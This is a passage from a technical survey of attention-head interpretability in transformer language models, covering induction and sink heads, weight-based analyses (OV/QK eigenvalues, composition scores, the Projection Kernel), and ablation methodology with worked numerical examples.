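Ordinary text has the opposite problem, because it may rarely trigger the behaviour. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (Adler, Byers and Crovella, 2026) measures how far each head's output departs from a prediction based on its average attention between pairs of tokens. On ordinary text, GPT-2's induction heads ranked in the bottom third of heads on this measure. When each passage appeared twice in a row, four of them (5.1, 6.9, 7.2 and 7.10) showed the largest increases of any heads in the model. Head 2.7, which carries information about position, showed the largest decrease.

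Repeating real passages is a good intermediate test because the text keeps its normal structure but also contains repetition for induction heads to copy. Another option is to test only the positions in ordinary text where the next token has already appeared. Xu did this with OLMoE and found that ablating the four induction heads identified on random tokens reduced accuracy 7.5 times as much as ablating random heads in the same layers. For these heads, the induction label also held on ordinary text.

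### Query and target positions

A label can also change with the position from which the researcher measures attention. Xu first classified heads at the last of 256 positions, then repeated the classification at positions 50, 100, 150 and 200. In a 124-million-parameter model, 11 of the 14 heads that attended to their own position and 7 of the 9 previous-token heads kept the same label at all five positions. Most of the changes were between these two classes.

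One head more or less would shift these percentages by 7 or 11 points. The test also left out the five induction heads, because an induction head has a target only when the current token repeats an earlier one.

The score itself may cause some of the instability. If the selectivity baseline covers only the tokens that the query can see, reaching the threshold of 30 requires 37.5% of the attention from a query at position 50, far more than from one at the last position.

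Scores mislead more when they measure attention to the wrong target, even if it is off by only one position. The main "induction" score in a study by Bayat Makou and colleagues measures attention to the earlier copy of the current token, which is the duplicate-token pattern. They acknowledge this and also report results for the standard target, one position later. Their percentages imply that, of the 1,088 heads across five Pythia models, about 27 qualify under the duplicate-token version, compared with 100 under the standard one. Yet the two versions give 86.9% of heads the same label, because most heads are sinks or have diffuse attention with either target. Agreement figures are more informative when reported separately for each label.

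### Thresholds that do not transfer

Xu's induction score threshold of 50, set on Pythia 410M, was somewhat too high for Pythia 1B and lower than necessary for OLMo 1B. In OLMo 1B, ablating just the two heads that scored above 100 had the same effect as ablating every head that scored above 10.

A check that takes less compute is to compare each head's score with a noise floor, which Xu calculated for each model from 500 random target positions. The floor varied little between models, but the share of heads above it ranged from 4.7% in OLMo 1B to 27.3% in OLMoE. In Pythia 410M it was 18.5%, or about 71 of 384 heads. Since the floor is the 99th percentile of chance scores, about four of those 71 may have exceeded it by chance.

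Labels for heads close to a threshold can also be fragile, even when a conclusion about the whole group is sound. When Bayat Makou and colleagues halved or doubled their thresholds, 7% to 35% of the labels changed. Their main conclusion about sinks still held in all 25 combinations of model and threshold, with sink heads significantly under-represented in the core of the circuits the team found.

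Some researchers let the threshold adapt to each model. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) sorts the induction scores from high to low and looks for the elbow where the curve flattens. The number of heads to keep is

K = max(min(K_elbow, K_0.1), K_0.3)

where K_elbow is the number of heads up to the elbow, and K_0.1 and K_0.3 are the numbers scoring above 0.1 and 0.3. If these are 12, 9 and 4, the rule keeps 9 heads. If the elbow comes after only 3 heads, it keeps 4. It never drops a head that scores above 0.3 or keeps one that scores below 0.1.

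The study applies this rule to models before and after fine-tuning. The elbow can move between the two, so a head may gain or lose its label even if its score stays the same. Comparing the scores directly shows whether the head has changed.

### Averages over too few sentences

Researchers studying BERT, an older transformer in which tokens attend in both directions, were already dealing with unreliable averages several years ago. Their methods varied by role. One study called a head "local" if its strongest attention fell on a neighbouring token at least 90% of the time, but called it "syntactic" if it beat a simple baseline by at least 10%. Pande, Budhraja and colleagues (2021), in *The heads hypothesis*, replaced these rules with a single score. They called the set of tokens that a role predicts a "sieve" and defined

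sieve bias = (average attention to tokens in the sieve) / (average attention to all tokens)

If a head gives 60% of its attention to two separator tokens in a 20-token sentence, the separators receive an average of 0.30 each. That is six times the average of 0.05 across all tokens in the sentence, so the head's sieve bias is 6. A head that spreads its attention evenly scores 1.

The scores varied greatly between sentences. For one head, a few very high scores pulled the average above 3, although a statistical test could not confirm that the true mean was that high. Pande and colleagues therefore assigned a role only if a one-tailed test on 1,000 inputs showed that the mean exceeded 3 (p < 0.05):

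z = (mean − 3) / (standard deviation / √N)

They chose a threshold of 3 because it was the first whole number above the overall average of about 2.8. They tested for each role separately, so a head could have more than one role. On average across four tasks, 73% of heads attended to separators and other special tokens, BERT's counterpart of the sink pattern, and only 9% had no role. About 71% of syntactic heads were also local, since grammatically related words are often close together.

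The test improves on a bare average, but its result depends on the number of sentences. A head with a mean score of 3.1 and a standard deviation of 5 fails on 1,000 sentences (z = 0.63) and passes easily on 100,000 (z = 6.3), although its behaviour is the same. A head can also still be labelled because of extreme scores on a minority of sentences. Reporting the share of sentences on which the head exceeds the threshold would show when this happens.

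A single passage is more likely to give a misleading label for other heads than for sink heads. In *Pattern-Based Matrix Analysis Under Permutations*, sink heads had their most common label on 96% to 99% of the 20 passages, while other heads had theirs on 64% to 74%. For a non-sink head, a label from one passage would therefore differ from the usual label about a third of the time.

Averaging can produce an effect that is missing from individual examples. Adler and colleagues found that head 6.2 in GPT-2 seemed to respond to the names of months when they averaged its behaviour for each word (p = 0.00014). When they looked at individual occurrences of those words, the effect was close to zero (p = 0.75). The same test on individual occurrences clearly detected head 9.8's sensitivity to dates, so low statistical power is unlikely to explain the difference. They attribute the difference to small,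 consistent errors in the predicted average for a word, and base their descriptions of heads on individual occurrences.

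## Reading a head's function from its weights

Unlike attention scores, which depend on the text a researcher chooses, a model's weights are the same on every input, so a role read from them could hold on any text. But a head's matrices are hard to interpret directly because they act on the residual stream, whose individual numbers have no obvious meaning. Elhage and colleagues avoided this problem in small models by using the token-to-token tables introduced earlier, whose rows and columns both correspond to tokens.

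### The OV table and its eigenvalues

Write a token as a vector t, with a 1 in that token's place and zeros elsewhere. Its embedding is W_E t. A head that gives the token all of its attention adds W_OV W_E t to the residual stream, which changes the logits by W_U W_OV W_E t. This gives the OV table, written M from here on:

M = W_U W_OV W_E

Each column lists what the head adds to every logit when it attends to a given token. The diagonal holds each token's effect on its own logit, so a copying head should have large positive numbers there.

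Elhage and colleagues summarise the table by its eigenvalues. An eigenvector v is a mixture of tokens that the table only rescales, by a factor called the eigenvalue:

M v = λ v

If λ is positive, attending to the mixture raises the logits of that same mixture. For example, singular words might raise the logits of singular words and lower those of plural words, and vice versa. A random matrix has about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones, and many complex ones, so a large majority of positive eigenvalues suggests copying. The usual score is

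score = Σ λ_i / Σ |λ_i|

The score runs from −1 to 1. The numerator equals the sum of the table's diagonal, the total effect of all tokens on their own logits. Complex eigenvalues come in pairs whose imaginary parts cancel in the numerator but increase the denominator. A pair like 2.3 ± 1.6i, which Adhikari found in a tiny IOI model, would score 4.6/5.6 = 0.82 on its own. Adhikari calls the score the "fraction of positive eigenvalues", which is misleading because one reported value is −0.65.

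Computing the eigenvalues of a table with 50,000 rows and columns would be very slow, but it is unnecessary. In GPT-2 small, each head works with vectors of only 64 numbers, so the table splits into a tall matrix and a wide one:

M = A B, where A = W_U W_O (50,000 × 64) and B = W_V W_E (64 × 50,000)

If A B v = λ v and λ is not zero, multiplying both sides by B gives B A (B v) = λ (B v). The 64 × 64 matrix B A therefore has the same nonzero eigenvalues as the full table. All other eigenvalues are zero and add nothing to either sum.

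### Three tables for two tokens

Suppose the vocabulary contains only "cat" and "dog". In each matrix below, the columns are the attended tokens and the rows are the tokens whose logits change, both ordered "cat", then "dog".

| OV table | Attending to "cat" adds | Attending to "dog" adds | Eigenvalues | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity: rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1 to "cat" | 1 to "dog" | 1, 1 | 1 |
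| Swap: rows (0, 1) and (1, 0) | 1 to "dog" | 1 to "cat" | 1, −1 | 0 |
| Lopsided: rows (1, 10) and (0, 1) | 1 to "cat" | 10 to "cat", 1 to "dog" | 1, 1 | 1 |

The identity copies perfectly, while the swap never copies. The swap's behaviour is completely regular, yet it scores 0, the same as a random matrix would on average. A head that mapped each day of the week to the next would also score 0, because no day would raise its own logit. A score near zero is therefore evidence that a head doesn't copy, but the head may still do something systematic.

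The lopsided table has the same score as the identity matrix, even though attending to "dog" mostly promotes "cat". The eigenvalues of a triangular matrix are its diagonal entries, so this table's eigenvalues would still both be 1 if the 10 were 10,000.

Eigenvalues describe a matrix well when its eigenvectors are at right angles. Mathematicians call such a matrix normal, and the identity and the swap both qualify. In a non-normal matrix, large effects can be invisible in the eigenvalues. The lopsided table can stretch a vector by a factor of 10.1, its largest singular value, while neither eigenvalue exceeds 1. Li (2026), in *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint*, includes a measure of this problem:

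departure from normality = √(‖M‖² − Σ|λ_i|²) / ‖M‖

where ‖M‖, the Frobenius norm, is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The result is 0 for the identity and the swap, and √(100/102) = 0.99 for the lopsided table.

Elhage and colleagues warn of an even worse case, in which every eigenvalue is positive but some tokens lower their own logits. For example, the table with rows (4, −3) and (2, −1) has eigenvalues 1 and 2, so it scores 1, but attending to "dog" lowers the logit of "dog" by 1.

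A simple safeguard is to also check the columns by counting how often a token raises its own logit more than any other. The identity passes for both tokens, but the lopsided table fails for "dog". Elhage and colleagues considered this test and the diagonal as alternatives, and concluded that none of the options fully captures what people mean by copying. For instance, in slightly larger models they saw heads that copy a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words instead of the words themselves.

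### Copying heads in small models

In a one-layer attention-only model, Elhage and colleagues found that 10 of the 12 heads had strongly positive OV eigenvalues, a sign of copying. They also inspected the largest table entries and concluded that these heads copy.

Reading a head's OV table alongside its QK table also explained some of the model's mistakes. A head that attends from "in" or "at" back to "keep" can make "mind" and "bay" more likely, which helps with "keep in mind" and "keep at bay". But what the head writes depends only on the attended token, so it must also promote "keep in bay" and "keep at mind". Errors of this kind appeared often in the tables.

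Strongly negative scores can identify heads that subtract information. *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) studies a model trained to continue sequences in which each term is a linear function of the previous one. In the second layer, a head's QK matrix resembled the identity and its OV matrix resembled minus the identity, so the head found vectors similar to the current one and subtracted them. The eigenvalue score confirmed that the second-layer heads were negative copiers. Elhage and colleagues suggest that some heads that attend mainly to their own position and have large negative eigenvalues may be clearing old information from the residual stream.

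### The QK table and induction heads

The same steps on the attention side give the QK table:

QK table = W_Eᵀ W_QK W_E

Each row is a query token, each column is a key token, and each entry is their attention score before softmax. Positive eigenvalues suggest that tokens attend to earlier copies of themselves or to similar tokens. The 64 × 64 shortcut also works here.

The eigenvalues of a QK table can also change when the head's attention pattern does not. Softmax depends only on differences within a row, so adding a constant to a whole row has no effect on the pattern, but it can change the eigenvalues. For example, subtracting 3 from every entry of a 2×2 identity table gives the rows (−2, −3) and (−3, −2). The eigenvalues change from 1 and 1 to −5 and 1, and the score falls from 1 to −0.67, although the head behaves exactly as before. Subtracting each row's mean first removes this ambiguity,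 but gives rare tokens as much influence as common ones. Elhage and colleagues also note that QK entries are not comparable between queries, and see no clearly right way to normalise them. The OV table has a similar ambiguity, since adding a constant to a whole column raises every logit equally and leaves the model's probabilities unchanged.

For an induction head, this basic table is the wrong one, because the keys it matches depend on what an earlier previous-token head has written. If that earlier head attends fully to position j − 1, the stream at position j becomes

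x_j = W_E t_j + W_OV(prev) W_E t_{j−1}

The induction head's score for position j then includes the term

t_iᵀ [W_Eᵀ W_QK(ind) W_OV(prev) W_E] t_{j−1}

The matrix in brackets compares the current token with the token before position j. If its eigenvalues are mostly positive, the head attends to whatever followed an earlier copy of the current token. The head's keys depend on another head's output, which Elhage and colleagues call K-composition.

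In a two-layer attention-only model, they computed the eigenvalues of this table and of each head's OV table. For every induction head, both sets of eigenvalues were almost entirely positive. They had first noticed these heads because of their strong K-composition, so they considered whether the result was circular. But strong composition only requires the matrix to be large, not to have positive eigenvalues. The result is good evidence for the mechanism in that model, although the causal scrubbing experiments described earlier showed that real induction heads also use other inputs, especially in their queries.

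### What the token tables leave out

Larger models have several components that these tables leave out. Some are easy to add, but others make it impossible to describe a head with a single table.

Researchers can fold layer normalisation into the neighbouring weights, apart from a scaling factor that depends on the size of the vector. This factor multiplies each column of the OV table by a positive number, which preserves the order of the logits within the column but can change the eigenvalues. In the table with rows (4, −3) and (2, −1), tripling the second column ("dog") lowers the eigenvalue score from 1 to 0.20. Elhage and colleagues avoid this problem in the first layer by normalising every embedding in advance. In later layers the factor varies with the context, so rankings within columns are safer to use than the eigenvalue score.

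**Early MLPs.** GPT-2's first MLP changes each token's representation so much that researchers often include it when they analyze a head's weights. For head 10.7, which suppresses copying, McDougall and colleagues replaced W_E with the first MLP's output for each token. *Improving Transformers with Dynamically Composable Multi-Head Attention* (2024) adds that output to the original embedding and reports better results than with the embedding alone. One head turned out to map objects to their broader categories. Both versions still give one vector per token, so the eigenvalue shortcut still works.

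*Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* (2023) instead adapts the top-five test that Wang and colleagues used on the name movers. That test starts from the residual stream after the first MLP on actual prompts. This stream also contains the first attention layer's output, so the test doesn't rely on weights alone.

**Biases.** Queries and keys can have biases, b_Q and b_K. Expanding their dot product gives

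x_iᵀ W_QK x_j + b_Qᵀ W_K x_j + terms that are the same for every j

The query bias adds a term to the attention score that makes the head prefer certain tokens whatever the query, and W_QK does not include this preference. The terms containing the key bias are the same for every key, so softmax cancels them. McDougall and colleagues found that the query and key biases made little difference for head 10.7. A value bias adds the same vector to the head's output wherever the head attends, because the attention weights sum to 1.

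**Positions.** GPT-2's position vectors create terms that compare positions with positions and positions with tokens. The token table omits all of them, so a previous-token head may show no clear pattern in it. Many newer models use rotary positions, which rotate queries and keys by angles that depend on where they are in the text. The QK matrix then depends on the distance d between two tokens:

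W_QK(d) = W_Qᵀ R_dᵀ W_K

where R_d is the rotation for that distance. The usual product W_Qᵀ W_K is only the matrix for d = 0, a token attending to itself. A researcher who uses it alone to label a head in a rotary model is assuming that the head's matching looks similar at other distances.

Despite these complications, researchers can describe a head in a full model by carefully analyzing its weights. McDougall and colleagues found that for 84.70% of GPT-2's vocabulary, attending to a token through head 10.7 put that token among the ten whose logits fell most. They then checked real text, where tokens the head attended to strongly were among the ten most suppressed 78.24% of the time.

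For the QK side, they used unembedding vectors as queries to represent tokens that the model was about to predict. For 95.72% of tokens, the query scored highest with the key for the same token. GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so this could have been ordinary matching between similar vectors. When they used the first MLP's output for both queries and keys instead, the match was much weaker, which supports their account that the head responds to predictions. The agreement between weights and real text makes this case more convincing than a high score from either alone.

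### Composition scores between heads

Weights can also suggest which heads work together. A later head can use an earlier head's output in its queries, keys or values, and Elhage and colleagues measure each possibility with a composition score. For keys, it is

K-composition = ‖W_QK(later) W_OV(earlier)‖ / (‖W_QK(later)‖ ‖W_OV(earlier)‖)

The score is high when the earlier head writes strongly in directions that the later head's keys read strongly. For queries, the formula uses the transpose of W_QK, and for values it uses the later head's W_OV. By default, the score expected from random matrices of the same shape is subtracted.

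The published diagram of these scores for their two-layer model contained an error. Their software had reordered the matrices to save time, as in the eigenvalue shortcut, but reordering a product can change its Frobenius norm. The corrected diagram still showed the link between the previous-token head and the induction heads. It also showed a link that the original had missed, in which two induction heads read from a head that attends to the last several tokens.

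The score also identifies expected links in larger models. Li ranked every earlier head by its K-composition with each of three induction heads in GPT-2 small (5.1, 5.5 and 6.9). The previous-token head 4.11 ranked first each time, out of 60 or 72 candidates. In Pythia 410M, head 5.2 ranked first for all three induction heads tested, out of 128 to 176 candidates.

Multiplying either matrix by a constant leaves the composition score unchanged. Differences in strength between directions do affect it, though. Suppose an earlier head writes in direction a with strength 10 and in direction b with strength 1, and all directions are at right angles:

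- If the later head reads a with strength 10 and an unrelated direction c with strength 1, the score is 100/101 = 0.99.
- If it reads b with strength 1 and c with strength 10, the score is 1/101 = 0.01.

The heads share exactly one direction in both cases. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) argue in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* that this weighting can hide real connections. They also found that the scores changed substantially after standard preprocessing that simplifies a model's weights without changing its output.

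### The Projection Kernel and head 4.7

Yamagiwa and colleagues propose a measure that ignores strength altogether. A head's output matrix W_O can write only in a limited set of directions, a 64-dimensional subspace in GPT-2 small, and a later head's query, key or value matrix reads from another. The Projection Kernel (PK) measures their overlap:

PK = Σ cos² θ_i = ‖Uᵀ U′‖²

The columns of U and U′ are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the two subspaces, and the θ_i are the angles between the subspaces' best-matching directions. PK ranges from 0 (no overlap) to 64 (identical subspaces). In both cases in the example above, it would be 1 out of a possible 2. For random subspaces of GPT-2 small's size, the expected value is 64²/768, about 5.3, so even unrelated heads overlap somewhat.

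PK and the composition score mostly agree across the 9,504 pairs of an earlier and a later head in GPT-2 small, with rank correlations of 0.84 to 0.89. But among pairs in the top 3% on either measure, which a researcher would look at first, the correlations are only −0.25 to 0.19.

Yamagiwa and colleagues tested which measure is more useful by checking whether the highest-scoring pairs contained heads with known roles. They used 36 labelled heads, mostly from the IOI circuit of Wang and colleagues. The table shows the area under the precision–recall curve, where 1 is perfect. A quarter of the heads have labels, so a random ranking would score roughly 0.25.

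| Link from the earlier head's output to | Projection Kernel | Composition score |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | 0.446 | 0.227 |
| Keys | 0.451 | 0.352 |
| Values | 0.289 | 0.215 |

PK was clearly better than the composition score for queries and keys. The strongest links it found included those from the S-inhibition head 8.10 to the queries of name mover 9.6, and from previous-token heads to the keys of induction heads. For values, two general measures of matrix similarity did better than either, scoring above 0.4. On average, PK also beat the composition score in BLOOM-560M and Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct.

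But the test favours links that matter for IOI, so a strong link between two unlabelled heads counts as a mistake even if it is important for another task. PK also misses some known connections. Links from duplicate-token and induction heads to the keys of S-inhibition heads were absent even from the top 30. Ignoring strength is also a drawback, because a connection through two strong directions may matter more than one through twenty that the model barely uses. It makes sense to compute both scores and investigate pairs that rank highly on either.

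Head 4.7 also stood out in the PK rankings, although it had no role in the IOI circuit. Its values read directions that many earlier heads write to, and the keys of many later heads read the directions it writes to. Yamagiwa and colleagues guessed that it was an identity head, in which each token attends mainly to itself, and confirmed this by examining its attention patterns.

The label describes where head 4.7 attends, but the head's purpose is still unclear. The residual stream already carries information forward at each position, so a head that only repeated it would seem redundant. PK cannot show whether the head strengthens the information or erases it, because reversing the sign of W_O leaves the subspace unchanged. A natural next test would be to examine the head's OV eigenvalues, since positive eigenvalues would suggest that the head strengthens the information and negative ones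 that it erases it.

All of these measures treat the head as the natural unit. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) instead splits a model's attention weights into smaller learned components that can span several heads. Most components of W_Q and W_K had some weight in every head of their layer, and none belonged to a single head. Some of those weights may be too small to matter, but the result suggests that one head's matrices may contain only part of a computation.

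### Sorting heads by the spectrum of W_QK

Several researchers have tried to classify heads from the spectrum of W_QK (its eigenvalues or singular values) without using tokens. This would take very little compute, since it requires no text and no runs of the model.

*Spectral Taxonomy of QK Circuits in Transformer Models* (2025), a blog post by Shantanu Darveshi, proposes the most explicit scheme. The scheme takes the squared singular values of each head's W_QK, divides them by their mean, and makes a histogram of the results. A clustering algorithm then sorts the histograms into six classes. In the Qwen3 models, each class's average histogram closely fits a gamma distribution, a standard family of distributions over positive numbers.

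The classes have names like "Class_1" because Darveshi leaves linking them to behaviour for future work. Darveshi chose six clusters because they gave clear plots. A good fit to a gamma curve shows that the spectra are regular, but not that heads in the same class do the same thing.

The classes probably also miss important differences, because singular values measure how strongly a head matches queries with keys, and across how many directions, but not which queries match which keys. For example, the identity and the swap both have singular values of 1 and 1, so the taxonomy would put them in the same class. Yet as QK tables, the identity would make each token attend to itself, while the swap would make it attend to the opposite token.

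Eigenvalues keep some of this information, and Li tested whether they are related to known roles. Any W_QK is the sum of a symmetric part, which gives the same score when query and key are swapped, and an antisymmetric part, whose score changes sign. Li measured the size of the antisymmetric part relative to the whole matrix, and the share of positive eigenvalues weighted by size. Li points out that two other papers' formulas for the balance between the two parts, when applied to the weights, can be calculated from the antisymmetric measure. The score in *The underlying structures of self-attention* (2025) rises with symmetry, so it ranks heads in the opposite order. The ratio in *The Routing and Filtering Structure of Attention* (2026) divides the antisymmetric part by the symmetric part, so it ranks them in the same order.

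The table gives the rank correlations with attention-pattern scores across GPT-2 small's 144 heads:

| Property of W_QK | Previous-token | Duplicate-token | Induction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative size of antisymmetric part | +0.47 | −0.59 | −0.50 |
| Share of positive eigenvalues | −0.63 | +0.59 | +0.57 |

The spectrum contains information about function, but the correlations are too weak to label individual heads. Duplicate-token and induction heads are also nearly indistinguishable, which makes sense because both match tokens by content. An induction head differs in that its keys come from an earlier head, but its own W_QK does not include that head's weights.

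Heads with the same role can also have different spectra in different architectures. Li ranked the heads in seven models by how much of their spectrum is imaginary, a sign of rotation. In the three rotary models, the five strongest previous-token heads had median percentiles of 79 to 89. In the four models with other position schemes, the medians were 14 to 26. Someone applying a rule learned from GPT-2 would therefore look for Llama's previous-token heads at the wrong end of the ranking.

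Researchers can also mistake a mathematical necessity for a learned feature. An earlier study of one GPT-2 head had found that 33 of the 64 largest eigenvalues of the symmetric part were negative, and suggested that this explained why the head suppresses itself. O'Desky (2026), in *On attention heads and bilinear forms*, checked 9,512 heads in 14 models and found that exactly half of the nonzero eigenvalues of the symmetric part were negative in every one. A short identity shows why:

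xᵀ W_QK x = (W_Q x) · (W_K x) = ¼‖W_Q x + W_K x‖² − ¼‖W_Q x − W_K x‖²

With 64-dimensional queries and keys, this is a sum of 64 squares minus another sum of 64 squares, so almost any weights give 64 positive and 64 negative eigenvalues. Because these counts are almost always the same, only the sizes of the eigenvalues can distinguish one head from another. O'Desky sorts heads by those sizes and suggests that the resulting types may help to classify behaviour, but has not tested whether they do.

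A coarser classification has done better in a behavioural test. Yang, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomy-of-Heads*, calculate the effective rank of W_QK from its singular values σ_k:

effective rank = exp(−Σ p_k log p_k), where p_k = σ_k / Σ σ

The effective rank is 2 for the identity and the swap, and 1.06 for the lopsided table, where one direction dominates. Yang and colleagues predict that heads with low effective rank retrieve information from far back in the text, while the rest need only the first and most recent tokens. They hid a passkey in a text of 32,000 tokens and restricted more and more of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's heads to the first 128 and last 256 tokens. When they restricted low-rank heads first, the model quickly lost its ability to recall the passkey. Restricting high-rank heads first had little effect, and restricting heads in random order had an effect in between.

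This shows only that singular values can predict whether a head depends on distant text. The label is also relative, because the method ranks heads within each layer and labels a fixed share of them retrieval heads. At the setting used for most of the experiments, half the heads in every layer receive the label regardless of their behaviour.

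## Removing a head to see what depends on it

Attention patterns and weights show what a head does, but not whether the model needs the head. Ablation tests this by replacing the head's output, running the model again and measuring how much the predictions change. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) traces the method to Michel and colleagues, who in 2019 zeroed BERT's 144 heads one at a time and found that most contributed little. The heads with the highest attention weights were not always the most important.

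The result of removing a head depends on what replaces its output, which prompts and positions the researcher uses, how many heads they remove together, and how they measure the effect.

### What replaces the output

The simplest replacement for a head's output is zero. Zero ablation tests whether the model can do without everything the head writes, including any part that is the same on every input. Later layers may rely on that constant part, so zeroing a head can cause damage unrelated to the task. Heimersheim and Nanda consider replacing the output with its mean slightly more principled, because zero has no special meaning for a head's output.

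Mean ablation replaces a head's output with its average over a dataset. This removes only what varies between inputs, so the choice of dataset matters. If a head signals in every IOI sentence that the next word is a name, its average output over those sentences still carries that signal, and mean ablation would miss that contribution.

Resample ablation replaces a head's output with its output on another input, which tests whether the model depends on the difference between the two inputs. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Swapping activations between these prompts reveals components that distinguish Merkel from Biden, but not those that indicate the answer is a country. Using activations from an unrelated prompt changes much more, but the effect varies with the prompt chosen. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023),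 in *The Hydra Effect*, used 15 replacement prompts and found that the average effect was much more reliable than the effect from any single prompt.

Suppose a name mover adds 3 to Mary's logit relative to John's. If later layers do not respond, zeroing the head lowers the logit difference by 3. The head's average output over prompts with many different names favours neither Mary nor John, so mean ablation also lowers it by about 3. But if the replacement output comes from the same sentence with the roles reversed, the head adds 3 to John's logit relative to Mary's and the logit difference falls by 6, even though the head is equally important in all three cases.

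Some researchers create the second input by adding random noise to the embeddings of key words. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) found evidence that this disrupts the model's normal mechanisms. On clean IOI prompts, the name movers gave the indirect object 0.58 of their attention. When noise was added to the subject's second mention, they split their attention between the two names (0.26 and 0.21). Head 0.10 normally helps by detecting the repeated name, but noise made it look harmful. Zhang and Nanda recommend replacing words with similar ones instead, so the model still receives a normal sentence.

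### Prompts and positions

The heads a researcher finds can depend on which words in the prompt they change. Zhang and Nanda ran the model on altered IOI prompts and restored one head's original output at a time, which is the reverse of ablation. They detected at most one of the three name movers when they changed the subject's second mention, but they found all three in almost every version of the test when they changed the two names in the first clause.

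The position where a head's output is replaced matters for a similar reason. Head 0.10 detects the repetition at the subject's second mention, so replacing its output only at the final word would miss this role. Replacing the output at every position is safer for a first search, but it may combine the effects of several roles. Repeating the test at one position at a time can separate them.

Effects also vary between prompts of the same kind. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured the effect of every connection between components in GPT-2 small on individual prompts. The standard deviation of a connection's effect across prompts was often about half its mean. Averaging over 100 prompts would reduce the standard error to about 5% of the mean, so the average can be reliable even when the effect on any one prompt is not.

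Turning such averages into a list of important components creates a larger problem, because a small change can move a borderline component on or off the list. Méloux and colleagues repeatedly redrew their prompts and used fast approximations to list the important connections. On average, two of these lists overlapped by 0.56, measured as the number of connections on both lists divided by the number on either. The researchers tentatively suggest requiring an overlap of at least 0.8, based on at least 100 redraws, before calling a result stable.

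Their results also depended on the choice of replacement. For Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, on a task that requires a later year than the one in the prompt, mean replacement gave 28 connections and replacement from an altered prompt gave 16. The reported overlap of 0.571 equals 16/28, so all 16 were among the 28. When they used the altered prompt and also took the median of the effects instead of the sum, they found 10 connections, only 3 of which were among the 28.

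### How to measure the damage

Each common measure answers a slightly different question.

| Measure | Question | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Does the right answer still rank first? | Misses damage too small to change the top answer |
| Logit difference | Does the model still prefer the right answer to a chosen wrong one? | May change only because the wrong answer's logit changed |
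| Log-probability | How well does the right answer compete with all others? | Barely changes when the model is already nearly certain |
| Probability | The same, on a scale from 0 to 1 | Adding 2 to a logit can add 1 percentage point or 40, depending on the starting point |
| KL divergence | How much do the predictions for all tokens change? | Includes changes unrelated to the task |
| Loss on ordinary text | Does general performance suffer? | Can hide the loss of a rarely used ability |

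Heimersheim and Nanda recommend calculating several of these metrics, since doing so takes little extra work, and trusting the logit difference most when the metrics disagree. They also suggest checking the two logits separately to see which one changed.

Probability is an especially poor metric for detecting harmful heads because it can't fall below zero. In one of Zhang and Nanda's tests, the original answer had an average probability of 0.03 on the altered prompt, so restoring a harmful head could lower it by at most 0.03. Restoring head 11.10, one of the two negative name movers, lowered it by 0.022, which was below the detection threshold of 0.027. Zhang and Nanda did detect the head when they used the logit difference, which has no lower limit.

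### One head or several

Ablating heads one at a time can miss heads that do the same thing. Heimersheim and Nanda compare this to logic gates. If the model needs both of two heads, as in an AND gate, removing either one breaks the behaviour. If either head is enough, as in an OR gate, removing one has no effect, so both look unimportant. Restoring heads one at a time to an altered run detects both heads in an OR gate but misses both in an AND gate, because restoring only one doesn't recover the behaviour.

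Xu gives a good example of overlapping heads. The small model from the codeword experiment has 51 million parameters and 128 heads, and was trained on a mix of the recall task and simple stories. Xu chose four heads in layer 0 whose output became much more varied as the model learned the task, then zeroed them separately and together. "Harder recall" uses distracting words and a longer gap between the codeword and the question.

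| Heads removed | Recall accuracy | Harder recall | Loss on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.843 | 0.221 | 1.706 |
| 0.3 | 0.831 | 0.217 | 1.712 |
| 0.6 | 0.807 | 0.210 | 1.740 |
| 0.14 | 0.772 | 0.181 | 1.715 |
| 0.15 | 0.596 | 0.179 | 1.725 |
| All four | 0.151 | 0.129 | 1.823 |
| Matched set (0.0, 0.1, 0.5, 0.7) | 0.847 | 0.340 | 1.802 |
| All 16 heads in layer 0 | 0.129 | 0.132 | 3.963 |

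The accuracy drops from removing each of the four heads separately add up to 0.366, but removing all four together lowers accuracy by 0.692. Testing the heads one at a time therefore misses nearly half of their joint effect. The redundancy is only partial, since removing head 0.15 alone lowers accuracy by 0.247. Xu concludes that no single head is sufficient, but removing one head tests whether the other three are enough without it. Testing whether one head is sufficient would require keeping it and removing the other three.

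The gap between 0.366 and 0.692 also does not prove that the remaining heads become more active when one is removed. Suppose the right answer leads by 2 logits, and each of four heads contributes 1. Removing one head leaves a lead of 1, so the model still answers correctly, but removing all four puts the right answer 2 behind. Accuracy drops only when all four are removed, even though no head has changed its behaviour. Xu's table does not report logits, which could show whether the effects add up.

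Group ablation can also mislead, because a group can include heads that contribute little or nothing. When Xu removed six heads from a 124-million-parameter model, accuracy on an induction task fell from 16.1% to 0.85%. Separate tests showed that three were induction heads, which contributed 5 to 10 percentage points each, and the other three were previous-token heads, which contributed at most 1 point each.

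### Why the control matters

The matched-random control tests whether removing any four heads from layer 0 would cause the same drop in recall accuracy, from 0.843 to 0.151. It removes the same number of other heads from the same layers. In the 51-million-parameter model, this left recall accuracy unchanged but raised the loss on ordinary text by 0.096, almost as much as the 0.117 increase from removing the four recall heads. General damage to the model therefore does not explain the drop in recall.

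Removing all 16 heads in the layer shows how large the effect could be, and removing only the four produces 97% of that drop in recall. Xu infers that the other 12 contribute essentially nothing to recall, but removing the four had already lowered accuracy to 0.151, which left little room for a further drop. Removing the 12 and keeping the four would test this better.

One control set can also behave oddly. Removing the matched set raised accuracy on the harder recall task from 0.221 to 0.340, for no obvious reason. Several random sets would show how much accuracy normally varies. If N random sets provide the comparison, a simple p-value is

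p = (1 + number of random sets with at least as large an effect) / (N + 1)

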